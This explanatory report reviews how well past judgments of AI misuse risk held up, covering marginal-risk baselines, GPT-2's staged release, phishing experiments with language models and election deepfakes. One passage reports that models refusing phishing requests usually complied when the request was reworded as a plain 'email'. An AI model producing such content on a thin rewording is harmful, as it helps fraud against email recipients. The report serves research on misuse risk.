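# Past judgments of which AI capabilities add misuse risk: what held and what failed

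## What it means to say an AI capability adds little misuse risk

Misuse risk is the risk that people will deliberately use a technology to do harm. With artificial intelligence (AI), the usual worries are fraud, hacking, disinformation, faked sexual images and help with making weapons. People did all of these things before modern AI existed, and almost any useful tool could help a criminal. The companies that build AI models, and the governments that oversee them, therefore need to know how much a model would add to what a criminal can already do.

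Since 2019, developers, officials and researchers have had to make that judgment about machine-written text, political deepfakes, image generators, voice cloning, models that write code, AI-assisted cyberattacks, chatbots with knowledge of biology, and open weights. (A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. If they are open, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it.) Sometimes they found little to worry about, and sometimes they raised an alarm. Wrongly dismissing a risk leaves people unprepared for a harm, while a false alarm keeps a useful technology from them and has them guarding against the wrong thing.

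The vocabulary for these judgments comes mostly from computer security and risk management. *Marginal risk* is the harm that a capability or release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, web search, skilled humans or other AI models. Those alternatives are the *baseline*. *Uplift* is how much better, faster or more cheaply a person can do a harmful task with the AI than with the baseline. A *threat model* states who would do the harm, by what steps and with what resources. A gang of ten callers phoning a list of pensioners in a cloned grandchild's voice is at least the start of a threat model, while "hackers could use this" is too vague to be one. An *attack pathway* is a particular route from a capability to a harm, such as the gang's phone calls, and most capabilities have several.

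"This model adds little misuse risk" is shorthand for the claim that the model adds little to a particular baseline for particular wrongdoers taking particular steps, given the prices and defences at the time. People usually leave out these details, which causes much of the difficulty in checking old judgments.

### Choosing the baseline

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes four baselines an AI developer can use: human performance on the task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can determine whether a capability counts as adding risk before anyone runs a test. For example, a new chatbot that can coach a novice through a fraud may help much more than a public library would, but no more than a competitor's chatbot with the same skill.

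The 2025 workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reduces the choice of baseline to two options. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems (for example, by allowing only 2023-level technology), while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline applied. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that companies still had no shared baseline.

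The contentious comparison is with a competitor's model. As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted at least six companies whose safety policies referred to this comparison, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The argument is that if a rival has already released a model that will help with an attack, a company with an equally capable model takes on the burden of strict safeguards but prevents very little. This holds only if wrongdoers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues think the first two conditions are questionable and the last is unlikely to hold.

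If each new model is compared only with the last one, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps growing. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month, and so together raise it by 10%. Its moral objection is that poor security at one virus laboratory does not excuse equally poor security at another. This is a strong argument against using low marginal risk to justify releasing a model. It is a weaker argument against measuring marginal risk, because anyone who keeps the baseline fixed at a given date will see the total rise.

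Other industries often set absolute limits. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must stay below one in a billion per flight hour, regardless of what rival manufacturers have done. Even when marginal risk is the right measure, it matters whether the increase is stated in absolute or relative terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

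### The six-step framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, February 2024) is the most influential attempt to make these judgments systematic. It presents a method for assessing the additional risk to society from open-weight foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators, relative to older technology, closed models or some other reference point. The method is adapted from threat modelling in computer security and also works for other AI capabilities. It has six steps.

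1. Threat identification: name the misuse, how it would work, who would do it and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency call for different analyses.
2. Existing risk: establish how much of this harm already happens without the models in question.
3. Existing defences: set out what already stands in the way, such as spam filters, platform rules or criminal law.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: show what the models add, given the existing risk and the existing defences. A chatbot that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates a risk. A phishing email that a filter would catch, whoever wrote it, adds little.
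5. Ease of defence: work out how defenders could respond to whatever is new, including with AI of their own.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the conclusion depends on, for instance how fast models will improve or how quickly criminals will take them up.

Kapoor and colleagues then used these steps to assess seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Six of the seven named the threat clearly. The analysis fell short at step four, where four studies presented no evidence of added risk by the framework's standard, and two presented some but made little comparison with closed models or older tools. For example, a study of disinformation showed that language models make text cheaper to produce, but left out the cost of distributing it, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably the larger expense.

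The one complete study, by Thiel and colleagues, concerned child sexual abuse material. It measured the existing risk, finding that less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. A later researcher can repeat the count to see what changed. Few judgments about AI misuse in those years included such a usable figure.

Kapoor and colleagues stress that calling a study "incomplete" does not mean it is wrong. They found that these studies, on their own, did not demonstrate added risk, which is different from demonstrating that the added risk was small. When they applied all six steps themselves, they found low added risk from automated searching for software flaws and considerable added risk from altered sexual images.

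They also list the framework's limits. It covers known kinds of misuse but not "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody has any prior understanding of. It offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks. It can show that groups such as model developers and social media platforms ought to coordinate, but it cannot make them do so.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) recommends the same comparison with existing tools and closed models, and reports that most evaluations still do not make it systematically.

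### Harm as a product of three numbers

The six steps tell an analyst what to look for. They don't tell anyone how the pieces combine, and here some simple arithmetic helps. Over a given period,

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

and the added risk is this product with the capability minus the same product without it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build their estimates this way, with one refinement. They split attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year, because AI might draw in new people and might also let the old ones work faster. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise treats expected harm as the basic quantity for misuse and separates the harm that would occur anyway from the part AI adds.

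Company safety policies have instead mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, as Murray and colleagues complain. A capability is only the source of a risk, and two invented examples show how far capability and risk can diverge.

The first way a capability can add risk is by lowering costs. Suppose a scammer spends $5 to reach each target, mostly on labour, and one target in a thousand (0.1%) hands over $2,000. The average return is 0.001 × $2,000, or $2 per target, so the scam loses money and nobody attempts it. Then an AI tool cuts the cost to $0.10 per target. Its messages are slightly worse than a human's, so the success rate drops to 0.08% and the average return to $1.60, but the scam now makes a profit of $1.50 per target.

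| Invented example | By hand | With the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per target | $5.00 | $0.10 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Gain per victim | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Average return per target | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| Profit per target | −$3.00 | $1.50 |

A gang that uses the tool to reach 100,000 people spends $10,000, finds 80 victims and takes $160,000 from them. An evaluator who compared only the quality of the messages would have correctly reported that the AI was worse than the baseline, but would have missed the entire harm, which came from the greater number of attempts.

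This is a *cost collapse*: a fall in the price or effort of an attack large enough to change who attempts it and how often. What counts is whether the fall crosses the break-even point. At a success rate of 0.1%, a drop from $5 to $2.10 per target changes nothing, and a further drop to $1.90 turns a crime that nobody commits into one that pays. A capability can therefore look harmless through several rounds of improvement and then stop being harmless after a small one. Agents matter here for the same reason. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human direction, and labour was most of the $5. (Real gangs have other limits, such as laundering the proceeds, and an attacker who wants to kill people isn't calculating a profit.)

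An attack's chance of success depends on the chance of completing each step. Suppose a fraud has three steps: find a suitable victim, win the victim's trust, and get the money past the bank's checks. The fraudster manages each of the first two 90% of the time, but the bank stops 99 transfers in 100. All three steps must work, so the chances multiply, and the fraud succeeds about 0.8% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01). The bank's checks are the *bottleneck*, the step that limits whether or how often an attack succeeds. Flawless AI help with finding and persuading victims would raise the total only to 1%. With the first two steps unchanged, raising the chance of passing the bank's checks to 90% would raise the total to 73%.

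Now make the fraudster less skilled, so that finding a victim and winning trust each work only 10% of the time. A chatbot would raise both to 90%. A separate tool that forges identity documents would raise the chance at the bank from 1% to 90%. The fraud as a whole then succeeds this often:

| Invented example | No forgery tool | With forgery tool |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| With chatbot | 0.8% | 73% |

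Either tool alone adds less than one percentage point, but together they add almost 73. This is a *composition effect*, harm that appears only when a capability is combined with other tools, data or services, so testing a single product would not reveal it. For the same reason, Williams and colleagues doubt that a second risky model adds nothing to the first, because the two may be good at different steps.

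*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, using estimates rather than counts of actual crimes. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on one kind, and language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates at scale. By these estimates, the AI available at the time raised expected harm in seven of the nine. More attackers, more attempts, better odds of success and larger losses all contributed. The human experts disagreed far more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the odds of success, partly because a probability cannot exceed one. Still, capability tests bear mainly on the odds of success, so people who rely on them learn little about the factors the experts disagreed on most. The team advises against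 using its exact figures for decisions.

### Scoring a past judgment

Five labels cover the ways a judgment about misuse can turn out, as of December 2026.

- Held: it fitted the evidence when someone made it, and events since have not overturned it.
- Expired: it fitted the evidence when someone made it, but later models or prices made it false.
- Wrong when made: evidence available at the time already contradicted it, or it rested on a mistake such as an unsuitable baseline or an overlooked attack pathway.
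- Alarm not borne out: someone warned of serious harm, and the harm has not arrived on the scale or by the date in the warning.
- Undecided: the evidence cannot settle the matter.

A warning that proves unfounded is an error, just as a missed danger is. Each label applies to a particular judgment about a particular model, so judgments on the same topic can get different labels. For example, a company may have been right about its 2019 model, while a commentator who extended the verdict to all later models was wrong. Whether a judgment "expired" or was "wrong when made" depends on what the judges could have known at the time, which hindsight tends to exaggerate. Vague wording makes judgments harder to assess. Murray and colleagues observe that a forecast that AI will raise damage "significantly" is very hard to refute, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise can be checked against the next year's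 totals.

Total harm is hard to attribute to a capability because nobody can observe the same year both with and without it. If fraud losses rise after voice cloning becomes cheap, some of the rise might have happened anyway. Uplift studies get around this on a small scale by comparing how well people do a task with and without the AI. But these studies are expensive, and they go out of date quickly because each one tests a particular model. They also measure performance on a task, which leads to harm only if people attempt misuse and those attempts cause losses.

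AI's effect on rare disasters is even harder to judge from past incidents. Suppose AI tripled the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 3%. The chance of five years without an attack would fall only from 95% to 86%. A period without attacks therefore rules out very high estimates of the danger but provides almost no evidence about smaller increases.

Crime figures are also incomplete. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that criminals design their activities to escape detection. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) examines the main American source, the complaints that victims send to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Many victims never complain. Losses to cloned voices were often counted under business email compromise, a broad category of fraud in which criminals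 pose as a colleague or supplier, and the earlier reports don't list them separately. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, is useful for confirming that a given case occurred, but its size depends on what volunteers and editors choose to include, so its growth doesn't prove that the problem is growing. Missing reports make reassuring judgments look more accurate than they were and alarms look less accurate.

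Finally, defenders adapt, so a warning can help prevent the harm it describes. Kapoor and colleagues account for this in their fifth step, which requires the analyst to anticipate how defences will change in response to the risk. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals have taken up generative AI, found signs that both models' built-in safeguards and crowded criminal markets were holding back new forms of harm. Earlier warnings helped bring about the safeguards but not the crowding, so anyone who predicted a flood of new crime and overlooked the crowding made a mistake. When defenders plainly acted on a warning and the harm did not appear, "undecided" is usually the fairer label for the prediction, unless the harm was also absent where nobody acted.

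## GPT-2 and machine-written text

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given the opening of an article, it wrote a continuation that sometimes stayed coherent for a page or more. OpenAI published a much smaller version but, unusually, held back the full model, along with the training data and training code.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible malicious uses of GPT-2: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password). It did not estimate how likely these uses were, or how much GPT-2 would add to what human trolls and spammers were already doing. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, said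 it was not sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

The same announcement described GPT-2's weaknesses. Getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable, but the model could do badly on technical topics. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

Over the next nine months OpenAI released larger and larger versions, leaving time between them to study the effects. It called this *staged release*. The full model came out on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

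| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Readers' credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | not given |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

OpenAI released the second version in May partly because many others could already train something as good. This is a marginal-risk argument with other developers' models as the baseline, and it grew stronger over the year. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times the size of the one OpenAI was withholding.

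### What the tests found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Irene Solaiman and colleagues, describes GPT-2's releases and the research that OpenAI and its outside partners did on them. The partners tested whether readers believed the text, whether software could detect it, and whether extremists could use it.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University ran the tests on readers. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. However, a person had generated the samples and periodically selected some to show. The test therefore approximates a staffed disinformation operation fairly well, but it is weaker evidence of what the model could do unattended. A later survey produced the credibility scores in the table. Increasing the model from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters raised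 the score by only 0.19 points, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

OpenAI built the detector by training a smaller language model to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web text. It caught about 95% of the full model's text. If a website checked a million posts, of which 10,000 were machine-written, and the detector was wrong about 5% of posts of either kind, it would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six flags would be false. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. It also found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and that accuracy fell when someone had fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on texts of their own choosing.

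Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism also used fine-tuning to test whether extremists could misuse GPT-2. They trained it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and the resulting models produced synthetic propaganda for each ideology. Detectors did poorly on this text, though they could still give an expert reason to suspect that a machine had written it. The experiment showed that the misuse was possible, but it was not evidence of marginal risk, because it did not show that extremist groups were short of propaganda or that more of it would win them more recruits.

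OpenAI also watched for real-world misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no case of anyone doing so. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding was weaker than it sounded, because the full model had not yet been released to the public and the 774-million-parameter version had been out for less than three months.

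This research mainly addressed how likely a single fake was to succeed. The announcement had argued instead that language models would lower the cost of producing fakes. Nobody measured how many more fakes people would produce as a result, and the tests did not cover the cost of getting fake text in front of readers.

### Was the alarm exaggerated?

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded GPT-2's gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also staged the release of Grover, a similar model.

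Several facts supported him. GPT-2 needed a person to discard its bad samples, other laboratories could build their own models, and automated phishing was not new. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes an experiment that Seymour and Tully published in 2018, the year before GPT-2. Their software selected likely victims and wrote each one a message based on topics from their social media timeline. Between 30% and 66% of the targets clicked. Short phishing messages evidently did not require a model that could write a page of coherent prose.

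Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued the other side in the same *MIT Technology Review* article. He said that if researchers ever built artificial general intelligence, they would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and since the field had none, it would have to create some. OpenAI treated GPT-2 as such an example. In November it acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its schedule so that others would have a complete test case to learn from.

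Clark's reply is a reasonable defence of the procedure, but it is not evidence that GPT-2 was dangerous, because it would hold equally well if GPT-2 had been harmless.

The rehearsal did have some influence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, adopted a similar approach, as did the Allen Institute with the University of Washington. The startup AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. But the procedure depends on the developer keeping control of the model between stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stability AI, which in 2022 offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days. (The wider argument over downloadable models has its own section.)

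The 2019 announcement's heavily hedged warning about GPT-2 itself was not borne out. Anyone has been able to download the full model for seven years, and nobody has publicly traced a large fraud or propaganda campaign to it. The nine-month release delay does not explain the lack of known campaigns, because it ended in November 2019. OpenAI's later judgment that releasing the last and largest version would add little risk held.

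The broader claim was that fluent machine text would be dangerous once it was good enough. OpenAI also said in November 2019 that misuse would become more likely if the output became more reliable and coherent. Later models met that condition, so GPT-2's harmless record is not evidence that they are harmless too. Their use in covert political influence campaigns is better discussed with deepfakes and elections. The effect of machine-written text is easier to measure in phishing, because researchers can send people test emails and count the clicks.

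### Phishing: AI against human experts

Criminals have long phished in two ways. They send one generic email to many people, which costs almost nothing per target but seldom works, or they research each target and write a personal message, which works much better but takes skilled labour. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) cites an estimate that the second method, called *spear phishing*, makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. An AI that wrote personal messages as cheaply as generic ones would remove the main reason the more dangerous method is rare.

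In 2023 AI was some way behind human experts at writing phishing emails. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports an experiment that tested such emails on 112 people. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, a much stronger successor to GPT-2. The rate was 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using a set of expert rules, and 19% to 28% for generic phishing. GPT-4 still did better than some had expected. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that in Lohn and Jackson's 2022 model of AI's effect on cyberattacks, AI matched human experts, at a 30% click rate, only under optimistic assumptions about its capabilities.

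A year later the gap seemed to have closed. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities, telling them to expect targeted marketing emails. The researchers built a tool that used the models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to search the web for each person, compile a profile, write an email and send it. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups, with these results:

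- 12% clicked on a generic phishing email;
- 54% clicked on an email by human experts;
- 54% clicked on an email from the fully automated tool;
- 56% clicked when a person could correct the tool's work before it sent the email.

The automated tool cost about four cents per email. Doing the same research and writing by hand took 34 minutes per target.

The tie between AI and experts is weak evidence that they perform equally well. With about 25 people in each group, the data are compatible with a true gap of 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, offering research positions to students of any discipline, whereas the AI wrote to each person individually. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment in a journal, so its matching figures are not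 a second result.

Czybik and colleagues ran a far larger test, emailing 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. For 3,310 people with information online, small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware searched for that information and wrote a personalized email, at about three cents per person. A senior security researcher wrote personalized emails to another 100 people, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one written by AI and one by a person.

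| Share of recipients who clicked | Generic email | AI-written email | Expert-written email |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (112 people) | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues (101 people) | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues (7,741 people) | about 4% | 10% | 24% |

The rates in the last row are low partly because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The human expert probably won clearly because Czybik and colleagues used much weaker models than Heiding and colleagues had, and because the expert wrote a separate email to each target.

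Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but part of that gap comes from who received which email. Only people with information online could get a personal message, while most of the generic emails went to people with none. When the team sent each generic email to about 300 people who did have information online, roughly 7% clicked on the AI-written one and 5% on the human-written one. Among comparable people, then, personalisation multiplied clicks by roughly 1.5 to 2. Having more information did not help the AI. Only 6.3% of the people with the longest profiles clicked, about half the rate for everyone else, apparently because the models lost the personal details when paraphrasing.

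### Does it pay?

Heiding and colleagues also modelled the criminal's profit. They assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, a rate borrowed from legitimate marketing, and that each payment is worth $136. With 54% of recipients clicking, an AI-written email brings in about $1.72 on average (0.538 × 0.0235 × $136). They allowed one minute of the criminal's time and five cents in other costs per email, then subtracted the average Russian wage, which the criminal could have earned in an ordinary job. That leaves about $95 an hour. On the same assumptions, a human expert who spends 30 minutes per email loses $2 an hour. They concluded that AI could raise profits by up to 50 times for large groups of targets.

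This overstates AI's advantage on the targets they tested. The experts' one email went to all 25 people in their group, so half an hour of work comes to 72 seconds per person. With that figure, the same formula gives the expert about $80 an hour. The model also counts 15 minutes of labour for every generic email, and in its results generic phishing never pays better than an average job. Yet criminals write a generic email once and send it to thousands of people, and the FBI received around 300,000 phishing complaints in 2023.

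AI's advantage is with large, varied groups, because a single shared email is unlikely to do well with them, as Heiding and colleagues point out. The figures from Czybik and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because the human wrote every email separately. At the Russian wage, seven minutes of work costs about 64 cents, or roughly $2.60 per click when 24% of recipients click. The AI was much less effective, but its clicks cost only about 30 cents each. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system adds a fixed cost of $16,120. On their middle assumptions, a criminal would need about 10,000 targets to earn that back, a number that a gang already sending bulk spam could easily reach.

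Safeguards did little to stop any of this. Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues openly asked for a phishing email, but they usually wrote one when asked for an "email" instead. A good phishing email often differs from an honest one only in the sender's intention. In tests for *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Meta's chatbot wrote a phishing email even though the request stated a malicious purpose.

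Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails in the test, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. In the study by Czybik and colleagues, the commercial filter the university used flagged one of 3,949 emails.

### What spammers did with it

Criminals did adopt language models. In *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the email-security company Barracuda and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago studied unwanted and malicious emails sent between February 2022 and April 2025. They trained detectors on the assumption that people had written the emails from before ChatGPT. They estimated that by April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of the spam in the collection. Their estimate for business email compromise was 14%.

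These shares do not measure added harm. When a spammer starts using a chatbot to write his emails, AI's share rises, but the victims are worse off only if the new emails work better or he sends more of them. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to fix typos and grammar and had not changed their strategies. Hao's adviser, Asaf Cidon, said in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* that nobody should yet be concerned about AI-generated spam so long as it remained text. The experiments suggest that AI helps criminals most with personalized emails, but as of April 2025 they were using it mostly for generic ones.

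Complaint figures cannot show how much harm AI-written phishing has caused. Phishing reports to the FBI rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so most of that period came before criminals had easy access to a good chatbot. OpenAI's 2019 prediction that people would use language models to automate spam and phishing has held, and the experiments show that cheap, personalized phishing is now practical. It is still unclear whether victims have lost more money as a result.

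## Deepfakes and elections

OpenAI's worries about GPT-2 included misleading news and impersonation, but by 2019 many people feared fake video more than fake text. A *deepfake* is an image, video or sound recording made with AI to show a person doing or saying something they never did. *Deep Fakes*, a 2018 paper by the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, described how an attacker might swing an election by releasing a damaging fake of a candidate just before the vote, leaving enough time for it to spread but too little for the candidate to disprove it. The paper also predicted a slower harm, the *liar's dividend*, in which a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist.

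Similar warnings came before the 2020 US election and after Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023. They peaked before 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was making them worse.

### The sceptics' argument

Simon, Altay and Mercier had already argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that these fears were exaggerated. They addressed the claims that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

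1. False content is already plentiful and usually free, and much of it goes unnoticed. Producing more matters only if people want more than they can find.
2. There is little sign that they do. The average internet user sees very little misinformation. A small, very active group consumes most of it, and its members seek it out because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions.
3. A falsehood has no effect until somebody sees it, and people's attention is limited. AI cuts the cost of making a fake but not the cost of getting it in front of people, so distribution is the bottleneck.
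4. Higher quality adds little. Photoshop could already make a false image look real, yet fact-checkers struggle mostly with cropped pictures and old footage in a false context. AI can also improve reliable news, which people see far more of. To tip the balance, it would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content.
5. Tailored messages still have to reach people through the same advertising systems. Studies of targeted political advertising mostly find small effects, because changing people's minds is hard.

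The third step matters most and is also the easiest to challenge, because production and distribution are not fully separate. If a fake is shocking enough, the people who share it and the journalists who report on it will distribute it for its maker. The evidence for the first two steps concerns what people read from day to day, so it is a poorer guide to the effect of one recording released two days before a vote, which is what Chesney and Citron feared. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

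*Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make political AI content and people who try to counter it, disputes that cost, quality and distribution are the main limits. It found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, to avoid legal trouble and reputational damage. Social context also affected whether the content caught on. If this explanation is right, people could abandon this restraint once the penalties are gone, even if reaching an audience remains just as expensive.

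### Counting the deepfakes of 2024

Sayash Kapoor, who also led the work on the six-step framework, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan tested the sceptics' case in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024). They examined all 78 cases in *WIRED*'s database of known uses of AI to create political content in that year's elections around the world. They judged whether each was meant to deceive. For those that were, they estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor.

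Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. The most common use among these was campaigning. For instance, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to read out messages he had typed. The other 39 cases were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that none would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to produce without AI. Four of these were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Excluding them, 35 of the 74 political cases were deceptive.

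They also point to *cheap fakes*, misleading material made with ordinary editing or none at all. Someone cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, an American educational group, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in its collection of misinformation about the 2024 US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

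The cost estimates are the most useful part of the study because they compare each fake with a baseline that excludes AI. They show that people could have made these fakes without AI. But Kapoor and Narayanan priced each item separately. Almost anyone could afford one fake at $300 without AI, but 10,000 different fakes would cost $3 million at that price. The estimates therefore don't rule out that AI could make large numbers of different fakes affordable.

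The sample is also biased, because it contains only cases that somebody noticed. A fake that fooled everyone would be missing. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the database may be incomplete, but they note that a list from the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, covered a longer period and had only 133 entries. The ratio of cheap fakes to deepfakes measures how common each was, which may differ from how many people each persuaded.

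Kapoor and Narayanan also predicted that their findings would hold as the technology improved, arguing that AI does not increase the demand for misinformation. Data from 2024 cannot confirm this prediction because it concerns later models.

### New Hampshire, Slovakia and the covert campaigns

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them not to vote. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. The magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025.

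Biden won the primary easily. Nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call, but the case fits the sceptics' account well. Every recipient heard the same recording, so a human impersonator could have made it. AI saved perhaps a few hundred dollars on production and nothing on the phone calls. The deception also required voters to believe that the president was personally phoning them to ask them not to vote.

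Slovakia is a harder case for the sceptics. Two days before its parliamentary election in September 2023, an audio clip spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to talk to a journalist about rigging the vote. Both said the clip was fake. Slovak law imposes a quiet period just before elections, which made the clip harder to rebut in the media. Šimečka's party came second, with about 18% of the vote to the winner's 23%.

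The clip's timing was just what Chesney and Citron had described, but its effect on the result is unknown. Polls had shown a close race, and Slovak voters were also responding to the war in Ukraine, the cost of living and a great deal of ordinary disinformation. With one election and no comparison group, nobody can separate the clip's effect from everything else.

Covert influence campaigns test the distribution argument more directly, because the people running them are trying to reach an audience without revealing who they are. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five such campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write or translate comments and articles. It rated each on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above two. In October OpenAI reported more than 20 influence and hacking operations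 that year, and said it had seen no sign that AI was helping any of them build viral audiences.

The campaigns had plenty of text but few readers, as one would expect if distribution is the bottleneck. But OpenAI's reports cover only the customers it caught, so they would leave out skilful operators who evaded detection and anyone running an open-weight model on private hardware. Engagement is also only a rough guide to persuasion, because it measures attention.

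Other reviews of 2024 mostly supported the sceptics. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI had not driven two of the biggest false stories of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief. *Don’t Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) concluded that traditional sources of influence had overshadowed AI. Simon and Altay were in effect assessing their own prediction, but the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, also found that many of the predicted threats had not appeared in large volumes. The council also claimed that AI did not affect the outcomes of US elections, which is probably right but goes beyond what anyone measured.

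The alarm that deepfakes would overwhelm the 2024 elections was therefore not borne out. The sceptics' judgment about fake media held for that year.

### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, American campaigns were using AI-generated video openly and on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, finds ads that use AI by looking for disclaimers, following news reports and having its staff check for AI visuals (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Its counts are too low because many ads give no sign that AI was involved. The counts also include ads that AI merely enhanced, so they don't measure the number of deepfakes.

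| Published in 2026 | AI ads identified so far | Spending on them so far |
|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | over $137 million |
| November, after the vote | not given | $187 million |

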